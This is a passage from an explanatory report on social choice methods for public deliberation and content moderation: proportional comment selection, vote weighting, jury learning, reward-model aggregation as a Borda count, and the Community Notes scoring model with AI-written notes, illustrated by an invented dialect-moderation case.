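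In the example, this rule would include statement 6, statement 7 and at least one statement from the sixty, so everyone would have a statement they approve of. If the rule fills one place at a time, it chooses statement 7 first, although it has the least support. A diversity rule considers how different the statements are and ignores their popularity, so a very unusual comment can displace one that many people support.

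Bridging favours statements that opposing groups agree on. One common version scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. If the organiser treats the 60, the 25 and the 15 as three opposing groups, all seven statements score zero, because at least two groups give each statement no approvals. If someone then adds a compromise, such as sending disputed dialect posts to reviewers who speak the dialect, and 40% of each group approves it, it scores 40% and ranks first, even though its 40 approvals are fewer than any of statements 1 to 5 received.

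A panel looking for common ground would want to read that compromise. But bridging can hide strong demands that only one group makes, such as statement 6. It also requires the organiser to decide which groups matter and find out who belongs to them. If the platform sorts users into political left and right, it could overlook group B.

### Justified representation and its balanced form

Justified representation guarantees a hearing to groups that are large enough and share an opinion, without anyone having to name the groups in advance. Aziz and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 for elections in which voters approve candidates for a committee. In a review, statements take the place of candidates.

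Let *n* be the number of participants and *k* the number of places on the list. A list of *k* statements satisfies justified representation if it meets this condition:

- For every group of at least *n/k* participants who all approve at least one statement in common, at least one member of the group approves at least one statement on the list.

The threshold reflects proportionality. With 100 people and five places, a group of 20 is a fifth of the participants, so it can reasonably expect one place. In the example, the list must include statement 6 because the 25 people who approve it exceed the threshold, but it may leave out statement 7, which only 15 people approve.

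The condition is fairly easy to meet. Statements 1 and 6 are enough to satisfy it, because all sixty members of the largest group approve statement 1 and the 25 approve statement 6. The other three places can go to any statements. If the organiser fills them by number of approvals, the list becomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The sixty then get four of the five places (80%), and 15 people still approve nothing on the list.

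Balanced justified representation spreads the participants evenly over the list. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Generative Social Choice*. With simple approvals, a list satisfies it if someone can assign every participant to one statement on the list so that two conditions hold:

- Each statement has the same number of participants assigned to it, or as near as rounding allows.
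- No group of at least *n/k* participants exists whose members all approve some statement in common but are all assigned to statements they do not approve.

(Hafid and colleagues print a stricter second condition, under which someone in the group must be assigned to the very statement they all approve. No list could meet that version here, because 60 people approve statement 1 and only 20 can be assigned to it.)

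In the example, each place represents 20 people. The organiser can build a list by repeatedly choosing the statement approved by the most people who don't yet have a place, then assigning 20 of those people to it.

| Place | Statement chosen | Approvals from people not yet assigned | People assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statement 1 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | Statement 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | Statement 6 | 25 | 20 |
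| 4 | Statement 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | No statement has enough | At most 15 | The remaining 20 |

Once four places are filled, all 60 members of the majority have a statement they approve, so they have no further claim. Of the 20 people left, 5 approve statement 6, which is already on the list, and 15 approve statement 7. Neither group reaches the threshold of 20, so nobody can claim the fifth place. The organiser could give it to statement 7, which would leave everyone with a statement they approve. But the rule also permits statement 4 or 5, so the organiser needs to decide in advance how to fill unclaimed places.

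With only these seven statements, the two forms of justified representation allow exactly the same lists. The balanced form differs in how it limits the majority, which is entitled to three places and gets a fourth only if the organiser chooses to give it one. It can also protect a majority. Suppose participants add three statements that nobody approves. A list of statement 1, statement 6 and these three satisfies the ordinary condition, although it gives the sixty only one statement they approve. The balanced form rules out this list, because 40 of the sixty would be assigned to statements they do not approve.

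Another method gives each person less weight as more of the statements they approve join the list. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes a scoring rule in which each person adds 1 point for the first listed statement they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The sixty people's first statement adds 60 points, their second 30, their third 20 and their fourth 15. Statement 6 adds 25 points and statement 7 adds 15. The highest-scoring list again contains three of the sixty's statements and statement 6, and statement 7 ties with a fourth statement from the sixty for the last place.

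Grossi contrasts this rule with a coverage rule, which counts only how many people approve at least one selected statement. The coverage rule would always include statement 7, because a fourth statement from the sixty would not cover anyone new.

### Tests on real comments

Hafid and colleagues compared these rules on comments that the discussion platform Remesh had collected from Americans about protests. They used six questions, each with 105 to 307 participants and roughly one comment per participant. Two of the questions were controversial, meaning that five randomly chosen comments left more than 20% of participants without any comment they approved of.

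On the controversial questions, ranking by approvals represented participants no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. Bridging consistently did better than ranking by approvals. For lists of only two or three comments, the proportional rules usually did best, especially a version of the balanced rule that the researchers designed to avoid near-duplicates. On longer lists, the diversity rule sometimes did better than the two standard forms of justified representation.

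The proportional rules picked comments with about as much cross-party support as those picked by ranking by approvals, but less than those picked by bridging. An organiser looking for one statement that every political group can accept would still do better with bridging.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a site keeps its usual ranking but also requires justified representation. The researchers, who work at Meta, used ten questions from Remesh and lists of eight comments. Their program first adds comments that cover large unrepresented groups, then fills the remaining places using the site's usual score.

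| Usual ranking | Participants with nothing they approve | After adding justified representation | Fall in the list's usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 18% | 5% | About 5% |
| Bridging across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | About 6% |
| Software that scores the text for qualities such as respect and curiosity | 4% | 2% | About 15% |

The requirement lowered bridging scores only slightly because one or two comments were enough to meet it on every question, which left at least six places for the usual ranking. In the worst case, the requirement could reduce an eight-comment list's bridging score to an eighth of what it would otherwise be. Revel and colleagues show that the loss is much smaller when participants fall into a few groups that each agree on something.

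The text-scoring software could still put group B at a disadvantage, even though it did surprisingly well without the extra requirement. Revel and colleagues cite earlier research finding that software for detecting incivility disproportionately flags comments in African American English. Ranking comments with such software could push down group B's complaints about the classifier for the same reason the classifier removed their posts.

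The results from Revel and colleagues and from Hafid and colleagues support similar conclusions, but they are not independent confirmation because both teams used the same collection of Remesh data. Hafid and colleagues also found broadly similar results in data from the Habermas Machine's online assembly in the United Kingdom. That check was limited because each group had only five people and five opinions, and the data did not allow a test of bridging.

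Both teams ran offline tests. They re-ranked old comments and calculated who would have approved something on each list. No participants saw the new lists, so the tests cannot show whether a better list would lead to a better discussion or a fairer verdict.

Many of the votes were also predictions. Remesh participants vote on only a few comments each, and the platform estimates how they would have voted on the rest. Polis, another discussion platform, simply fills each gap with the average vote on that comment. Grossi objects that such methods attribute opinions to people who never expressed them. The estimates could be especially misleading for group B. If nearly all the votes on a comment come from group A, filling the gaps with the average would make group B appear to agree with group A. An organiser should publish the share of each group's votes that are estimates.

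### Arguments for and against sorting by approvals

Despite these results, sorting by approvals remains common. Janssens and Van De Putte examined eight platforms that governments or political organisations use for online discussion. Six let users sort proposals by number of approvals, and the platforms rarely explained why they had chosen a particular method.

Sorting by approvals is familiar from social media and lets people draw attention to proposals they think others should read. If equal numbers of people have read each proposal, a high approval count may also indicate quality. Random order loses this information and can fill the first page with proposals that hardly anyone supports, which may discourage participants. Sorting by date rewards people who post at the right moment or submit the same idea repeatedly.

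Janssens and Van De Putte reply that approvals are reliable evidence of quality only if voters are about equally competent, judge independently and find every proposal equally easy to assess. In practice, members of a group often vote alike, and unfamiliar ideas are harder to judge. A proposal may also get votes because its author is popular or good at using the platform, and people who are offline cannot vote.

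They add that a group can fill the top of the list without being a majority. In their example, 45 of 100 users approve the same ten proposals, 35 approve another ten and 20 approve a third ten. Sorting by approvals puts the first group's proposals in the top ten places, although the other 55 users approve none of them.

For the discussion stage, Janssens and Van De Putte favour coverage, because participants should hear every group's concerns, however small the group. They think a list should reflect group sizes when it sets the agenda for a meeting or the options for a vote. Their argument is philosophical, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence about which methods people regard as legitimate. They do cite a study of participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. In that study, people tended to see proportional methods as more legitimate than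 choosing the projects with the most votes.

Coverage can mislead readers, who may assume that statements 1, 6 and 7 have equal support because they appear side by side. The organiser can prevent this by printing the number of approvals next to each statement after voting ends.

Most large reviews can sensibly start by showing comments in random order with vote totals hidden, and later use a proportional rule to choose what the panel reads. If there are 600 comments and 1,500 participants each read 20, every comment would get about 50 readers. An approval rate based on 50 readers has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify comments with almost no support but not to rank comments with similar support. Organisers should announce the selection rule before they see any votes, because otherwise they could try several rules and keep the list they like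 best.

### When AI writes the summary

An organiser could also ask a language model to choose the comments or summarise all of them. Hafid and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, to choose comments. It sometimes returned fewer than they asked for, and its selections represented participants less well than those of most other methods. The researchers warn that the missing comments made the comparison unreliable, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

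Summaries can also leave people out, which is harder to notice because a fluent paragraph doesn't show what is missing. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions and had 4,500 people judge AI-written summaries, including how well they represented individual opinions. They then trained a program to predict these judgments and used it to compare 18 language models. The models had persistent weaknesses, especially in representing minority positions.

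Not every AI summary under-represents minorities. The Habermas Machine's first drafts did not, but it worked with small groups and its developers had trained it to predict each person's rankings. A general chatbot asked for "the main themes" of thousands of comments has no such safeguard.

Grossi also objects that participants cannot realistically retrace how a large language model produced a summary, whereas anyone with the votes and the rule can recalculate a proportional list. He suggests that organisers of important decisions should usually prefer a simpler algorithm, even if its results are somewhat less polished.

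An organiser who does use an AI summary can check it by asking participants how well it represents their own view and reporting the answers separately for each group. Suppose group A, 80% of participants, rates the summary 4.5 out of 5 on average, while group B, the other 20%, rates it 2. The overall average is 4, which hides group B's dissatisfaction. These ratings should come from people rather than a language model, because Zhu and colleagues found that language models' judgments of summaries agreed only weakly with people's.

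In a second check, two people independently list the positions they find in a random sample of comments before anyone reads the summary, then look for each position in the summary. This check does not require participants to return and answer questions. If 10% of comments express a position, a sample of 100 is almost certain to include it.

The organiser can also delete all the comments that express a minority view and ask the model for a new summary. If the summary barely changes, those comments had little influence on the original. Models can give different answers to the same request, so the organiser should run both versions several times. Shuffling the comments before each run would show whether their order affects the summary, another weakness that Zhu and colleagues identify.

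Linking each sentence of the summary to the comments behind it helps readers catch invented or distorted claims. But the links don't help readers find omitted opinions, because no sentence in the summary links to them. The organiser should also publish all the comments, with personal details removed, so that participants can look for their own position and object if the summary left it out.

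## Counting and weighting the votes

Reviewers may still disagree after reading the same comments and discussing the case, so the organiser needs a rule for turning their votes into a verdict. In the invented example, the verdict depends on the rule. Suppose 200 volunteers, 190 from group A and ten from group B, vote on whether the platform was wrong to remove the dialect post. They vote in the same proportions as their groups, so 35% of the volunteers from A and 80% from B say the removal was wrong.

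| Counting rule | Weight of a vote from A | Weight of a vote from B | "The removal was wrong" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1 | 1 | 37% | Removal upheld |
| Weighted to match the population | 0.84 | 4 | 44% | Removal upheld |
| Equal weight for the two groups | 0.53 | 10 | 57.5% | Removal overturned |

The raw count of 37% mostly reflects who volunteered. The organiser can correct this with post-stratification, which weights each vote by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the volunteers. Group B makes up 20% of users but only 5% of volunteers, so each of its votes counts four times. The weighted result is 44%, the same as in a vote of all users.

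Giving each group half of the total vote reverses the verdict. A vote from group B then counts 19 times as much as a vote from group A. The resulting 57.5% reflects a decision to give the two groups equal say, whatever their size, and is not an estimate of what users think.

### The price of weighting

Heavy weights make the result depend on a few people. Statisticians measure the cost with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise result:

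effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The 200 population weights add up to 200, and their squares add up to about 295. The ten volunteers from group B contribute 160 of that 295. Dividing the square of the total weight, 40,000, by 295 gives an effective sample size of about 136. With equal group weights, the squares add up to about 1,053 and the effective sample size falls to 38.

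| Counting rule | Effective sample size | Standard error | Effect of one changed vote from group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 200 | 3.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Weighted to match the population | 136 | 3.8 points | 2 points |
| Equal weight for the two groups | 38 | 6.6 points | 5 points |

In the last row, ten people carry half the vote. The result of 57.5% is only a little more than one standard error above half, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 45% and 70%. If two of the eight volunteers from group B who objected to the removal had voted the other way, the result would have been 47.5%. (The standard errors come from each group's votes separately. The effective sample size is a rougher guide, because it ignores differences in how much each group's members disagree.)

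This uncertainty matters when the volunteers' votes are used to estimate the views of a larger population. If the organiser has given these 200 people the power to decide, there is nothing to estimate, although very few people still determine the verdict.

The best remedy is to recruit more members of group B. With 100 volunteers from each group, equal weighting would lose no precision, and the standard error would be 3.1 points. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023) collected 54 ratings of each news article, 18 each from liberals, conservatives and others, so no rater needed a heavy weight.

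If recruitment fails, the organiser can cap the weights. Counting each vote from group B twice instead of four times would raise the effective sample size from 136 to 192. But the result would be 39%, five points below the population figure the weights were supposed to recover.

### Grounds for unequal weights

Correcting an unbalanced sample is the least controversial reason for weighting, because it gives each group only the influence it would have had if everyone had taken part. The main objection, as with quotas, is that it treats the volunteers as typical of the people who stayed away. Suppose all ten volunteers from group B came because the platform had removed their own posts, and all ten object to this removal. Population weighting would give 48% instead of 44%, because it multiplies the weight of their unusual views by four.

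Weighting by stake gives more influence to people who suffer more of the harm, but that harm is hard to measure. In the month described earlier, group B suffered half of the wrongful removals, so one organiser might give it half the vote, which would overturn the removal. Another might use its share of all removals, 4,000 out of 14,000, or about 29%. The weighted vote to overturn would then be 48%, and the removal would stand. The verdict changes when group B's share of the vote passes one third, and both measures are defensible. Neither counts the stake of people whom abusive posts target.

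Weighting by expertise can make a group more accurate on a factual question. If voters make independent errors, and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate rule gives a person who is right with probability *p* this weight:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

A speaker of the dialect who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The speaker would outweigh five of these less accurate reviewers voting the other way, but not six. Someone who is right only 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so the organiser would treat that person's "yes" as evidence for "no", which few reviewers would accept.

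Weighting votes by expertise suits questions of fact, not of value, and even on factual questions someone must decide who the experts are. A platform might choose its own policy staff, while group B might choose people who grew up with the dialect. The organiser can limit this dispute by asking speakers of the dialect what the phrase means, sharing their answer with all reviewers, and then counting all their votes on the verdict equally.

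Weighting votes by past accuracy seems fairer than weighting them by credentials because anyone can earn a good record. But the organiser needs correct answers to score reviewers against, and a short record is weak evidence of accuracy. A reviewer who got eight of ten cases right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Using earlier majority verdicts as the correct answers would be worse. If past dialect cases went like this one, members of group A agreed with the verdict 65% of the time and those of group B 20%. The formula would give group A a positive weight and group B a negative one, so the people who understood the posts would lose their influence because they had been outvoted.

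Some researchers weight votes by confidence instead. *Beyond Majority* tests a rule under which uncertain voters pass part of their support to others who reason similarly. The voters were groups of AI-generated answers, not people. In one study, the rule had mixed results against a simple majority vote. In a second, it mostly matched the majority vote on questions with one correct answer and did somewhat better on questions with several.

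### Who defines the groups

Most weighting schemes require the organiser to sort people into groups, often by age, sex or race. These traits may be poor predictors of how a person will vote. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analysed three collections of ratings in which many people judged the same texts. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged a text. Two people from the same group were at most about three percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups.

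In the invented example, group membership explains about 13% of the variation in votes, more than Wang and colleagues found for any trait. The example assumes that one group understands the post and the other often doesn't. An organiser should look for a similar reason to expect a trait to affect votes before weighting by it, instead of using whatever categories are on the sign-up form.

People who belong to several groups are harder to weight. Suppose young people are also scarce among the volunteers and each needs a weight of 3. Multiplying the weights would give a young member of group B a weight of 12, which could overcorrect if most of the volunteers from group B are young. Survey researchers often use raking instead, adjusting the weights to match the population on one trait, then on the next, and repeating until all the totals match. Raking doesn't help with stake weights, because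 no census records how much influence a person should have for belonging to two affected groups. The organiser has to decide whether to add the two stakes together, and should do so before seeing any votes.

### Jury learning, step by step

AI developers who train a classifier on people's labels usually pay several annotators to label each item and keep the majority's answer, so the classifier learns to imitate the largest group. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed making the developer choose whose judgments count.

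They used a collection of 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each one for toxicity from 0 to 4. If any rating of 1 or more means "toxic", two annotators disagreed about a comment 36% of the time. The method then has four steps:

1. A model predicts how every annotator in the collection would rate a new comment. It uses the text, what it has learned from that annotator's earlier ratings, and the groups to which the annotator belongs.
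2. The developer describes who should fill each of 12 seats. A seat can specify one trait, such as being a woman, or several at once.
3. The program randomly picks annotators who fit the seats and averages their predicted ratings. It does this 100 times, with a newly drawn jury each time.
4. The program takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict, so a few unusual juries have little effect.

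The verdict is a forecast of how the jurors would have voted, as they never see the new comment or talk to one another. The program also shows how many of the 100 juries would have decided differently, and it can search for the smallest change in the seats that would reverse the verdict. In the invented example, a jury with four of its 12 seats reserved for group B would split six to six on average. With three seats the average jury would uphold the removal, and with five seats it would overturn the removal.

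The model predicted individual annotators' ratings more accurately than a standard classifier did. The average error fell from 0.90 to 0.61 points on the five-point scale, and from 1.12 to 0.65 among Black annotators. A version of the model that was given each annotator's groups but not their individual identity had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement depended on identifying the individual.

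### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities, mainly on Discord and Reddit, to design a jury for a fictional platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. The moderators gave non-white jurors roughly three-quarters of the seats, 2.9 times their share among the original annotators. The share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as large as among the annotators, where it was very low.

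Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Seven cited a group's relevant experience or knowledge, and six cited past harm or marginalisation. Many combined arguments about how much a group is affected with arguments about its expertise, although the two can justify different weights.

With these juries, an average of 13.6% of decisions changed between "toxic" and "not toxic". The changes were more common on comments that divided the original annotators. But Gordon and colleagues compared the juries with a standard classifier, so some decisions may have changed because the new model predicted ratings differently, not because the moderators had chosen different people. Running the same model with a jury that matched the original annotators would have separated the two effects. The 13.6% figure also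 doesn't show whether the new decisions were better.

The researchers warn that a developer could deliberately leave out a relevant group, and that a platform could blame an unpopular decision on its simulated jury. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting anyone try different juries.

### Later tests of jury learning

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the method with a newer text model and tested it on five collections of ratings. It was often among the second-best methods, but in their main comparison it did much worse on toxicity ratings, the task for which Gordon and colleagues had demonstrated it. One possible reason is that only 40% of the annotators in that test also appeared in the training data, compared with at least 85% in the other four collections. Xu and colleagues'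 own system, which sends each prediction to parts of the model that specialise in different demographic groups, did best on the toxicity ratings.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt about what such models learn. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but giving it only each annotator's ID number improved them much more. Adding the demographic details to the ID number made little further difference.

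Neither kind of information helped for people who were not in the training data. The demographic details had mainly improved predictions for annotators with a unique combination of traits, because that combination identified them individually. The model had learned the habits of particular people and very little about their groups. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that Gordon and colleagues had not compared their system with one given only each annotator's identity.

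This finding fits jury learning's emphasis on individuals, but it limits what a developer can claim about a seat. If the data contain only three annotators from group B, the program has learned how those three rate comments. The developer could reserve six seats for group B and still not know what the rest of the group thinks. Gordon and colleagues' interface blocks a jury if the data contain too few suitable annotators.

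Wang and colleagues found some support for using demographic information. When they gave language models the annotators' demographic traits and prompted them to reason about how those traits might matter, balanced accuracy in predicting individual judgments, which gives offensive and inoffensive texts equal weight, rose only from 58.7% to 58.8%. But when they averaged the predictions across all the annotators of a text, the squared error fell by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.128.

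Averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks but keeps any real difference between groups. If 12 jurors have independent quirks, those quirks add a twelfth as much variance to the average as they would with one juror. A predicted average for a large jury may therefore be useful even when the individual predictions are poor. A developer should be more cautious about a group with only one or two seats, because little averaging happens within it.

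### Double thresholds

An organiser can require two levels of support instead of combining everyone's votes into one weighted total. Switzerland, for example, requires both a majority of voters and a majority of cantons to change its constitution. The platform could restore the disputed post if both a majority of group B and at least 25% of all users say the removal was wrong.

In the invented example, 80% of group B and 44% of all users object to the removal, so the platform restores the post. The choice of weights matters less here than under a single majority rule, because the results under the different weights (37%, 44% and 57.5%) are all above the 25% threshold. Whether group B meets its threshold still depends on ten volunteers. If the group were evenly divided, eight or more of ten randomly chosen members would object about 5% of the time.

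The 25% threshold prevents group B from deciding alone. Its members make up only 20% of users, so even if they all agreed, they would need support from about 6% of group A. Suppose a post in the dialect contains a real threat against members of group A, and 60% of group B but only 10% of group A want it restored. Together they make up 20% of all users, so the post stays down.

The organiser chooses both numbers. If the platform required a majority of all users as well as a majority of group B, the harmless post would stay removed, because 44% is not enough. Requiring two majorities favours whichever outcome applies when the vote fails, so it would help group B block a new restriction but not undo an existing one. The organiser should decide which outcome is the default before choosing the thresholds.

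Like quotas, double thresholds reward people who lie about their group. If six opponents falsely claimed to belong to group B, its vote would fall from eight out of 10 to eight out of 16, which is not a majority. Unlike bridging, this rule can also restore a post that most of group A wants removed.

Even the choice of a single threshold can change many decisions. Atreja and colleagues asked their politically balanced raters whether platforms should label 368 news articles as misleading, reduce their distribution or remove them. On 146 of the articles, between 30% and 70% of raters wanted a label. For many of these, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority could give different answers. Raters regarded removal as the most severe action and labelling as the least, so a platform could reasonably require more support for removal than for a label.

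### What pooled feedback hides

Developers also count votes when they train chatbots on human feedback, though they rarely describe it that way. In the usual method, annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each reply a score that predicts these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators disagree, a reward model trained on their preferences ranks replies by a version of the Borda count, an old voting rule. Each reply's score is its average share of wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the rule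 tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. This can produce sensible compromises, but also bland answers.

Pooling the comparisons hides how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer replies that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms students who need the money. If 80% of users each gain one point of benefit and 20% each lose ten, the total loss is two and a half times the total gain, but 80% of the votes still favour the change.

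Vote totals also don't show whether people are indifferent or divided. About half the annotators will pick each reply if nobody cares which one they get, or if half strongly favour one and half strongly favour the other. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot separate these cases, but two can under fairly mild assumptions. If each person compares two similar pairs of replies, indifferent people will often switch sides between the pairs, while people with strong views will usually stay on the same side. Organisers can see this pattern only if they keep each person's answers together.

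Training can enlarge a small difference between two replies' scores. In the standard formula, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the better-scoring reply by about 1.2 at a training strength of 1, and by about 7.4 at a strength of 10. A narrow majority among annotators can therefore lead to a chatbot that almost always takes the majority's side.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that people may disagree about the reply or may have judged it by different standards, but the developer still has to decide whose view should prevail.

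### How near-duplicates change the result

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose 100 annotators rank three replies to a question about the dialect: a short one, a correct detailed one, and a detailed one with an error. Seventy annotators put the short reply first, the correct detailed reply second and the faulty reply last. The other 30 put the correct detailed reply first, the faulty reply second and the short reply last. The developer then adds a paraphrase of the faulty reply, and annotators split evenly over which faulty version is better.

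| Reply | Average share of wins with three replies | Average share of wins after adding the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 70% |
| Detailed | 65% | 77% |
| Detailed, with an error | 15% | 27% |
| Paraphrase of the faulty reply | Not included | 27% |

The detailed reply moves into first place, although no annotator has changed their mind and 70% still prefer the short one. It gains because everyone prefers it to the faulty reply, and that preference now counts twice.

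This could happen by accident, because a language model often produces many versions of the same answer. It could also happen on purpose. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that people can easily copy an AI model's responses, or the whole model, and make small changes. If a leaderboard ranked models by average wins in this way, a company could enter several weak models that its main model usually beats.

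Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the table, 11 of the 70 people who like the short reply could put it back in first place by falsely claiming to prefer both faulty replies to the correct detailed one. The developer would then train the chatbot on votes that favour faulty replies over a correct one.

Some developers record only which reply won the majority in each pair. The short reply would still rank first, because it beats every other reply. But a 51% majority and a 99% majority would look the same in the data, and there would be no record of the 30 people who prefer detail.

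In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) keep the vote shares but give less weight to replies that closely resemble others. In the example, the two faulty replies would share the weight of one, and the short reply would return to first place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard training can be sensitive to near-duplicates and that their weighted version limits the effect. The weighted version was also more stable in a small test of replies to a single prompt, though the annotators were language models, not people.

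The same approach could help an organiser whose reviewers compare proposals instead of chatbot replies. But someone has to define how similar two items must be to count as near-duplicates, and the guarantee holds only for that definition. Software that misreads group B's dialect might treat two phrases with opposite meanings as near-duplicates.

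## Requiring agreement across opposed groups: Community Notes

A double threshold works only if someone has decided who belongs to each group. Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking programme, doesn't require anyone to assign raters to groups. Its software infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings of earlier notes, and X publishes a new note only when people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta and TikTok have adopted similar systems.

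At first, people wrote and rated all the notes. X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on the programme, so they have an interest in its success. AI writers can propose notes, which X labels as AI-generated, but only human ratings can get a note published.

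The volunteers have therefore become a very large rating crowd for AI output. From September 2025 to March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and volunteers gave them about 1.7 million ratings. These figures come from *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes European-style content regulation.

### The scoring model

Raters can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula that the core of the system uses to predict each rating:

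rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to find notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of rater u. Someone who calls nearly everything helpful has a high value, so their approval counts for less.
- i_n is the helpfulness of note n, after the model has allowed for who rated it. This is the score that matters most for publication.
- f_u is the viewpoint of rater u, expressed as a single number. On X it closely follows political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right.
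- f_n is the slant of note n on the same scale. When a rater and a note lean the same way, f_u · f_n is positive and the model expects a higher rating.

The software starts with only the ratings. It searches for the values that reproduce them most closely, with a penalty for values far from zero. The penalty is five times as heavy on the helpfulness score as on the slant. If a note's support could be due to either its quality or its raters' shared politics, the model therefore tends to attribute the support to shared politics.

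According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a note needs a helpfulness score above 0.4 and a slant between −0.5 and 0.5 to be published. In practice it also needs about ten ratings, and X applies further checks. Notes that have neither succeeded nor failed stay in "Needs More Ratings".

### A popular note that fails

Suppose 100 people rate a note that criticises a politician. Eighty are on one side, with a viewpoint of +0.5, and 20 are on the other, with a viewpoint of −0.5. All are equally lenient, so i_u is zero, and μ is 0.2. The 80 all call the note helpful and the 20 all call it unhelpful. Leaving out the penalty, the model has to satisfy two equations:

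0.2 + i_n + 0.5 f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n − 0.5 f_n = 0

Adding them gives a helpfulness score of 0.3, and subtracting them gives a slant of 1. The note fails both tests, although 80% of its raters called it helpful. A second note, called helpful by 80% of each side and unhelpful by the rest, has the same total support and passes easily.

| Note | Helpful ratings from the 80 | Helpful ratings from the 20 | Total support | Helpfulness score | Slant | Published |
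|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.3 | 1 | No |
| Broadly accepted | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |

The size of each side has no effect on the divisive note's score in this simplified version. If 95 people loved it and five rejected it, the two equations would be the same. A campaign group that brings in more supporters from its own side gains nothing, whereas the same tactic could easily win the open vote described earlier. (Adding the penalty lowers both notes' scores slightly but changes neither result.)

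Polis, the discussion platform, has a related measure called group-informed consensus. It sorts participants into a few groups by how they have voted and estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement. To avoid extreme estimates from small groups, it adds one to the number who agree and two to the number who voted. It then multiplies the shares, so a statement that one group rejects scores low, however small the group. The divisive note would score 81/82 × 1/22, or about 0.04, and the broadly accepted one 65/82 × 17/22, or about 0.61. Polis uses the measure to rank statements, while X uses its score to decide what the public sees.

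### Agreement between the wrong groups

X's model represents disagreement along only one dimension. Selvam and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that a model with more dimensions might bridge differences in tone or humour that have little to do with people's opinions. But one dimension can miss a division that matters in a particular case.

Suppose an AI writer mistakes the dialect phrase in the invented example for a threat and proposes a note saying so. Group B, who speak the dialect, make up 20% of raters and are spread evenly across the political left and right. If 90% of group A call the note helpful and everyone in group B calls it unhelpful, the average rating is 0.72 on both political sides. The note's slant is therefore zero and its helpfulness score is 0.52, so it passes.

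Reporting this result as agreement "across divides" would be consensus capture. An organiser who adopts the method should check whether the divide the software found is the one that matters in the review.

### How often X publishes AI notes

Findings about the programme seem to conflict on whether AI notes do better than human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and collected 108,169 ratings of its 1,614 notes and of 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X published a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones. The R Street Institute compared all AI notes with all human notes and found that X published a larger share of the AI notes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found the same for a later period.

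| Study | Period | AI notes published | Human notes published | Human notes in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% | Those on posts where their AI writer also proposed a note |
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% | All |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% | All |

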